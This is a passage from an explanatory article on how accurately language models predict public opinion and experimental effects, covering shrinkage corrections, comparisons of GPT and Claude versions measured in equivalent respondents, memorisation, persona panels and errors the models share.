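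The team also tested a second collection of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower there but comparable with those of pooled expert forecasts.

### Why the order can be right and the sizes wrong

Overly concentrated answers can inflate effects without changing their order. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 50 percent of people support a policy, that one message raises this to 52 percent and that another raises it to 54 percent. If its simulated answers are sharpened as much as a temperature of 0.5 would sharpen them, support comes out at 50, 54 and 58 percent. The predicted effects double from 2 and 4 points to 4 and 8, but the second message still has the larger effect.

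Real participants may also pay less attention than simulated ones. If half of them skim past a message and the other half move by 4 points, the average effect is 2 points. A model that simulates everyone as a careful reader would predict 4. This, too, would double every predicted effect if people were equally inattentive in every experiment. Either explanation fits the pattern Ashokkumar and colleagues found, but their results don't show how much each contributes.

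Inflated effects can lead researchers to recruit too few people, as can simulated answers that vary too little. Researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the real effect is 0.1, they need about 1,570 per group, and with only 390 they have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

### Shrinking every prediction by the same factor

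Multiplying every predicted effect by the same positive number, $k$, corrects a general exaggeration. Write $f_i$ for the predicted effect of message $i$ and $\tau_i$ for its real effect. The correlation doesn't change, because $k$ appears both in the covariance and in the standard deviation of the predictions, and cancels:

$$\text{corr}(kf,\tau) = \frac{k\,\text{Cov}(f,\tau)}{k\,\sigma_f\,\sigma_\tau} = \text{corr}(f,\tau).$$

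The order of the messages doesn't change either. In this invented example, $k$ is 0.5.

| Message | Real effect (points) | Predicted effect | Halved prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| D | 5 | 11 | 5.5 |

The correlation is 0.97 before and after halving, but the average error falls from 3.25 points to less than 0.4.

To find the best factor, researchers need some experiments with known results. The value of $k$ that gives the smallest squared error is

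$$k = \frac{\sum_i f_i\tau_i}{\sum_i f_i^2}.$$

If both the real and the predicted effects average zero, the best factor for shrinking the predictions is $r/s$, where $r$ is the correlation between real and predicted effects and $s$ is how many times larger the predictions typically are. With $r = 0.85$ and $s = 2$, the best factor is about 0.43. It is below one half because the predictions also contain random error, and shrinking them further reduces that error.

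Under the same assumption, the typical error, as a multiple of the typical real effect, is

$$\sqrt{k^2s^2 + 1 - 2ksr}.$$

Without shrinking, $k = 1$ and the error is 1.26. Predicting that no message has any effect would be more accurate, with an error of exactly 1, even though the original predictions have a high correlation of 0.85. Halving the predictions reduces the error to 0.55, and the best factor reduces it to 0.53.

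Shrinking predictions can't correct a wrong pattern. With the best shrinkage factor, the remaining error is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the error from predicting no effect, where $r$ is the correlation between predicted and actual effects. In the experiment on emotions and gender, this ratio is 0.46 for GPT-4, whose correlation was 0.89, and 0.998 for GPT-3.5, whose correlation was 0.07, so GPT-3.5 does hardly better than predicting no effect. Even if GPT-4 exaggerated effects more than GPT-3.5 did, its predictions would still be far more useful after this correction.

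### Where one factor is not enough

A factor fitted to one set of experiments may be wrong for another. Sharpening at a temperature of 0.5 doubles small effects when support is near 50 percent, but it shrinks them when nearly everyone already agrees. A rise from 90 to 92 percent is predicted as a rise from 98.8 to 99.3, about a quarter of the real effect. Halving the predicted effect, which would correct it near 50 percent, would make it less accurate here. If researchers combine questions with very different levels of support, the predicted effects may also be in the wrong order, which no single factor can fix.

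Before relying on a factor, researchers should test it on experiments they did not use to fit it, preferably ones on similar subjects and with similar populations. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about real people. A factor that works on average can still leave a particular prediction far off, or even with the wrong sign.

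Effects expressed as Cohen's d need a separate check, because too little variation in the model's responses also inflates d. Researchers can correct this by dividing the difference in means by a standard deviation from real people. Shrinking the difference itself would introduce a new error.

The same method can narrow exaggerated gaps between groups. In the invented survey, a model predicts 85 and 35 percent for two equally large parties, and the real figures are 70 and 50. The predicted average of 60 is correct, and multiplying each party's predicted distance from it by 0.4 changes the predictions to the real figures.

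Models also understate some gaps. In the 2024 climate survey, Kim and colleagues' six models exaggerated the gap between moderates and very conservative people, and multiplying the predicted gap by about 0.7 would correct it. The same models predicted a gap between women and men that was only about half its real size, so correcting it would mean multiplying by about 2. Multiplying both by 0.7 would correct the political gap but shrink the predicted gender gap to about a third of its real size.

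## Successive GPT and Claude models on polls of late 2026

Among the GPT and Claude models available in late 2026, newer versions and more expensive tiers usually predicted public opinion more accurately. Their direct estimates don't seem to exaggerate majorities in general, though the evidence is indirect. Both findings come from Bang and colleagues, who tested eleven GPT and Claude models and five open models on 961 older survey questions and 250 questions from new polls. The models answered twenty questions at a time, without searching the web.

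### Accuracy in respondents

Bang and colleagues express a model's accuracy as a number of respondents. A model is worth 23 respondents if its estimates of public opinion are, on average, as accurate as a poll of 23 randomly chosen people.

A random sample of $n$ people misses the real shares $p_i$ by an expected squared distance of $V/n$, where

$$V = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

For a model that predicts shares $q_i$, the squared distance is

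$$G = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2.$$

After averaging $V$ and $G$ over all the questions, the model is worth

$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

respondents. On a question that splits 60/40, $V$ is 0.48, and the typical error on each option is $\sqrt{0.24/r}$. That is about 19 percentage points for a model worth 7 respondents, 10 points for one worth 23, and 7 points for one worth 49. The open models were worth about 7 on the older questions, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 on the older questions and 49 on the new ones. To halve its error, a model has to become worth four times as many respondents.

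Researchers can also use the unit to combine a model's prediction with a real poll. They count the prediction as if it came from $r$ extra people, so 50 real respondents and a model with $r = 23$ give an estimate as accurate as a poll of 73 people. On a 60/40 question, this reduces the typical error from 6.9 points to 5.7.

The simple rule of predicting equal shares for every option is worth 4.4 respondents on the older questions and 5.4 on the new ones. Using another population's real answer to the same question is worth 9.8 respondents on the older questions, more than any of the open models.

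Accuracy varied widely between questions. On half of the older questions, Fable was at least as accurate as a sample of 59 respondents, which has an expected error of about 6 points on a 60/40 split. The worst tenth of the questions produced 51 percent of its total squared error. Researchers therefore can't rely on average accuracy when a single question matters a great deal.

### Newer versions and higher tiers

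OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three product lines: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a balanced model for everyday work; and Luna, which is fast and cheap. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than any of these. Anthropic's tiers run from Haiku, the cheapest, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. The table shows how many respondents each model is worth, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Model | 961 older questions | 250 new questions |
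|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.8 (9–11) | 14.4 (12–17) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9.6 (9–11) | 14.4 (12–17) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.2 (13–16) | 21.6 (18–26) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15.6 (14–17) | 26.2 (21–32) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20.3 (18–23) | 32.2 (25–40) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 17.2 (16–19) | 25.8 (20–32) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.7 (18–23) | 34.6 (27–43) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.5 (10–11) | 16.9 (15–20) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.2 (11–14) | 19.9 (16–25) |
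| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.7 (17–21) | 32.4 (28–38) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23.2 (21–26) | 49.1 (40–62) |

The Sol line improved with each version. From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1, its squared error fell by 30 percent on the older questions and by 33 percent on the new ones. For a 60/40 question in a new poll, that means the typical error fell from 10.5 points to 8.6.

The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol is small enough to be chance, since their intervals overlap heavily. The difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 is clearer, especially on the older questions, where the intervals don't overlap. Every model answered the same questions, so comparing two versions question by question would be more precise, but Bang and colleagues give intervals only for each model separately.

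A newer version doesn't always predict better, as Luna didn't improve from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6. In the new polls, Sol improved mainly on the American questions, where its three versions were worth 21, 30 and 42 respondents. On questions from the other eight countries, they were worth 22, 22 and 25. On the older surveys, GPT-6.1 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all seven programmes, including Afrobarometer, where it was worth 16 respondents, up from 10.

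More recent training data could explain part of the gain on the new polls. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 16 February 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 30 April 2026. Later data covers more of the events and politicians in an autumn poll. But it can't easily explain why Sol also improved on the older questions, because those surveys came out before any of the models.

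The Claude tiers avoid this problem, since Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four. Fable was worth more than twice as many respondents as Haiku on the older questions and almost three times as many on the new ones. A higher tier may be larger, have had different post-training, or both, and the comparison doesn't show which mattered. Size plausibly contributed, since base models predict surveys better with more pretraining compute.

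The test's format also affects small differences between models. When Bang and colleagues asked one question per call instead of twenty, Fable's worth on the older questions rose from 23.2 to 26.5 and Opus's from 18.7 to 20.5, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 20.3 to 19.4. Fable's gain was proportionally larger than the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol.

### Memory of published results

Fable's estimates on 21 questions from the General Social Survey were as accurate as a poll of 345 respondents, compared with 13 to 79 respondents on the other six survey programmes. A poll of 345 has a typical error of 2.6 points on a question that splits 60/40. Researchers have cited and republished the General Social Survey's results for decades, so Fable may have memorised them.

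Those 21 questions had little effect on the overall result. If Fable had been worth only 79 on them, its worth across all 961 questions would still have been about 23. A model could also have remembered results from the other programmes, which is why the new polls matter. When asked for their training cutoffs, the GPT models gave dates between June 2024 and August 2025. OpenAI publishes later dates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but even those are months before the polls began in October 2026.

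The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new polls as on the older questions, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Memorization therefore can't be the main reason some models beat others. All of them did better on the new polls, probably because 149 of the 250 questions came from the United States and most of the rest from Britain and other Western countries. The models also do better on those countries in the older surveys.

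A model can still benefit from remembering earlier polls on the same question, since presidential approval in October, for example, is usually close to approval in June. So Bang and colleagues also scored the 234 new questions that weren't regular tracking questions. The results hardly changed. Fable was worth 48, and the three Sol versions were worth 21, 26 and 31.

On a separate set of 246 questions from weekly polls by *The Economist* and YouGov, the best model was worth 75 respondents on questions that appeared in more than one report and 28 on those that appeared in only one. For 44 repeated questions, the previous poll's result alone was worth 286 respondents, far more than any model's unaided prediction.

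### An indirect test of extremeness

Bang and colleagues don't report how much the models overestimated the majority answer, but their rescaling of the predictions offers some evidence. They fitted a temperature $T$ and a second number that adjusts the share of answers such as "don't know". For the older surveys, they fitted both numbers on six programmes and applied them to the seventh.

If a model's estimates were uniformly too extreme, rescaling them to be less extreme would raise its worth. Rescaling slightly raised the worth of the two Luna models, from 9.8 and 9.6 to 10.2 each, and barely changed that of GPT-5.6 Sol (14.2 to 14.4) and GPT-6 Sol (15.6 to 15.5). It slightly lowered the worth of the strongest models, from 20.3 to 19.2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 23.2 to 21.7 for Fable.

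This test would probably have detected a large general exaggeration. On the older surveys, Fable's typical error on a 60/40 question is about 10 points. If that included a constant five-point overestimate of the majority, removing it would cut the squared error by about a quarter and raise Fable's worth to about 31. Removing a constant three-point overestimate would raise its worth only to about 25, a gain the test could easily miss.

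Flattening a model's estimates can help even if the model gets majorities right on average, because it reduces random error, as shrinking does for predicted experimental effects. The strong models gained nothing from flattening, so their estimates may already be about as moderate as they should be, given their accuracy.

Another of Bang and colleagues' analyses supports the same conclusion. One of their methods for combining the models' predictions let the weights add up to less than one and included a constant, so it could have made all the predictions less extreme if that had improved them. On surveys outside the fitting data, its combinations were worth 23.9 to 24.4 respondents, no better than ordinary weighted averages, which were worth 24.3 to 24.4.

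The models also kept the same ranking when the team scored them with KL divergence. If the stronger models had often been badly overconfident, they should have dropped in that ranking.

But a single temperature has the same weakness as a single shrinkage factor, because rescaling might not help a model that overestimates majorities in Europe and underestimates them in Africa. The paper also doesn't give the fitted temperatures, so it is unclear whether the correction flattened or sharpened each model's estimates. The team is releasing the models' outputs with its code, so other researchers could calculate the majority overestimate for every version.

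### Next-token probabilities and persona panels

The same correction had a large effect on three small open models, for which Bang and colleagues used next-token probabilities instead of stated percentages. Before rescaling, OLMo 3 7B was worth 1.8 respondents, Qwen3.5 9B was worth 3.9 and Gemma 4 12B was worth 1.3, all below the 4.4 for equal shares. Gemma's raw probabilities were hardly better than asking one random person. After rescaling, the three models were worth 6.2, 7.0 and 7.1 respondents, respectively.

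Bang and colleagues attribute the poor raw scores to overconfidence and to too little probability on answers such as "don't know". The correction addresses both problems, so its benefit isn't all due to flattening the predictions. Still, the improvement shows that rescaling can greatly help overconfident predictions, which makes its failure to help the strongest models more informative.

Qwen3.5 9B also gave stated percentages, so the two methods can be compared on one model.

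| Qwen3.5 9B | As given | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Stated percentages | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The stated percentages were better than the model's next-token probabilities before rescaling and slightly worse after it. The next-token probabilities therefore contained at least as much information about public opinion, but they were too concentrated to use without rescaling.

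Bang and colleagues also had three models answer as panels of sixteen personas. GPT-6.1 Sol's panel was worth 16.0 respondents, compared with 20.3 for its direct estimates, so the panel's squared error was 27 percent higher. Fable's panel was worth 22.0 respondents, compared with 23.2 for its direct estimates, and Qwen3.5 9B's was worth 7.5, compared with 7.0.

These losses are much smaller than the one Jang and colleagues found for GPT-4o, whose error roughly doubled when it answered through personas. GPT-6.1 Sol's panel of 16 personas was as accurate as a random sample of 16 people, and Fable's was more accurate. This may be because researchers can choose personas that represent the population more evenly than a small random sample would.

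This suggests that a persona's tendency to give one fixed answer is less of a problem in newer models, but the two studies used different questions and personas. Bang and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so a panel's answers could still vary too little.

### Real results in the prompt and gaps between groups

The newer Sol models improved more at using real survey results than at predicting opinion without them. Bang and colleagues tested this on the 246 weekly questions, which have results for twenty groups defined by demographics, 2024 vote, ideology and party. In one test, the prompt included the real results of half the questions in a poll, and the model predicted the other half. In another, the prompt gave the overall result for a question, and the model predicted each group's answers. The table shows how many respondents the predictions were worth, or how many group members for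 the group predictions.

| Model | Whole population, no results | With half the poll | Groups, no results | With the overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 | 19 | 7 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 21 | 6 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 29 | 14 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 21 | 32 | 15 | 88 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 47 | 17 | 130 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 31 | 54 | 27 | 163 |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, the worth for the whole population rose by about a quarter when the models had no real results and by about 60 percent when they did. Luna didn't improve without real results, but its newer version made better use of the overall result. The pattern was similar in the climate surveys, where GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was clearest when the personas included facts about how engaged people were with the issue.

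The figures for half the poll come from one random division of the questions, on which GPT-6.1 Sol happened to do better than usual. Its worth averaged 41 over five divisions, still well above the 29 and 32 of its predecessors on the first division.

Seeing results helped little unless they came from the same poll. On the four later reports, Fable's predictions were worth 30 respondents with no results, 31 with results from other pollsters in the same week, and 54 with results from the same poll. Part of the benefit came from closely related questions, such as ratings of several politicians, where the result for one is a good guide to the next. Questions in the same poll also share a sample and a pollster's methods, so seeing some of the results may help a model predict the quirks of that poll as well as public opinion.

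Simple arithmetic explains most of the improvement for groups. Suppose a model predicts that 50 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Democrats support a policy, and a poll finds 60 percent support overall. Adding the predicted 20-point gap to the poll result gives 80 percent for Democrats. This adjustment raised Fable's worth from 27 to 116, because its errors for a group were usually similar to its errors for the whole population, so they largely cancelled. Putting the overall result in the prompt raised it further, to 163.

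This calculation also tests whether the models exaggerate gaps. Bang and colleagues tried a version with fitted weights, which could shrink the predicted gap if it was usually too wide. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 64, GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 81 to 87, Fable rose from 116 to 123, and GPT-6 Luna had the largest proportional gain, from 11 to 16. If the stronger models had made every gap two to four times too wide, as the role-playing models in Shor and colleagues' study did with the gap between the parties, the weights should have helped them much more.

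The results may differ because one study asked for percentages and the other simulated individuals, or because they used different models and questions. Exaggerated party gaps could also have offset understated gender gaps in the fitting, as they would have in the 2024 climate survey.

### Errors that the models share

Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is poor evidence that they are right. On the older questions, when Fable missed a share by more than five points, GPT-6 Astra missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time. The squared distance between the two models' estimates averaged 0.011, while their squared distances from the survey averaged 0.028 and 0.031.

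Averaging several models also helps very little. If their errors were unrelated, the sixteen models together would be worth 207 respondents. With the best possible positive weights, they were worth 24.8, compared with 23.2 for Fable alone. On the new polls, the combination was worth 50 and Fable alone 49.

The 93 percent figure doesn't show whether the models tend to miss towards the majority or away from it. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) gives some evidence about the shared errors of six older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which answered 60 questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries. The models shared 58 percent of the variance in their errors, and 65 percent of that shared variance was the same in every country.

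If a model's error is the same across countries, a pull towards the majority is unlikely to be the only cause. That pull would raise an answer's predicted share where the answer is popular and lower it where it is unpopular, so the error would be constant only if opinion were similar everywhere. A fixed lean towards a particular answer, like the lean towards climate concern, fits the constant part of the error better.

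Researchers can also correct a lean of this kind without changing the temperature. Zerhoudi calculated the models' average error for each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for the other five. This reduced the average error in those five countries from 19.4 points to 12.9, while subtracting errors from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6. The method requires real answers from some countries, but flattening the predictions for every question by the same factor could not have made the same correction.

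### Harris and Trump in 2024

Direct estimates can still be very lopsided on a particular question. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared models' predictions of Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's favourability during the 2024 American election with five polls. Researchers had asked the models almost every day what percentage of voters would say in an exit poll that they had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of each candidate.

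All nine model configurations that gave usable answers overestimated Harris's favourability. The median estimate was about 60 percent, 10 to 15 points above the average poll. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o put it well above 80 percent, although the polls found nearly equal favourable and unfavourable shares. GPT-3.5-turbo was among the most accurate. The original GPT-4 gave no usable percentages, so the study provides no comparison between it and GPT-3.5.

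On these polls, newer GPT models gave more extreme and less accurate predictions, even though the predictions were percentages. The polls were so close that a nearly even guess would have done well, so GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy doesn't prove that it had more information about Harris.

GPT-4o's estimates for Trump were not extreme, which counts against a general tendency to push estimates towards 0 or 100 percent. The models' average estimates of his favourability differed by only about 10 points, so GPT-4o's was not far from GPT-3.5-turbo's. The errors were also smaller, typically 5 to 10 points. The models underestimated his favourability compared with Gallup and Quinnipiac and overestimated it compared with the other three polls.

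Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had much less information about Harris as a presidential candidate than about Trump, since she entered the race only months before the election and he had been in the news for a decade. Training data that over-represents people who like Harris could also explain the direction of the error. Web search didn't consistently correct the error, so missing recent information can't be the whole explanation.
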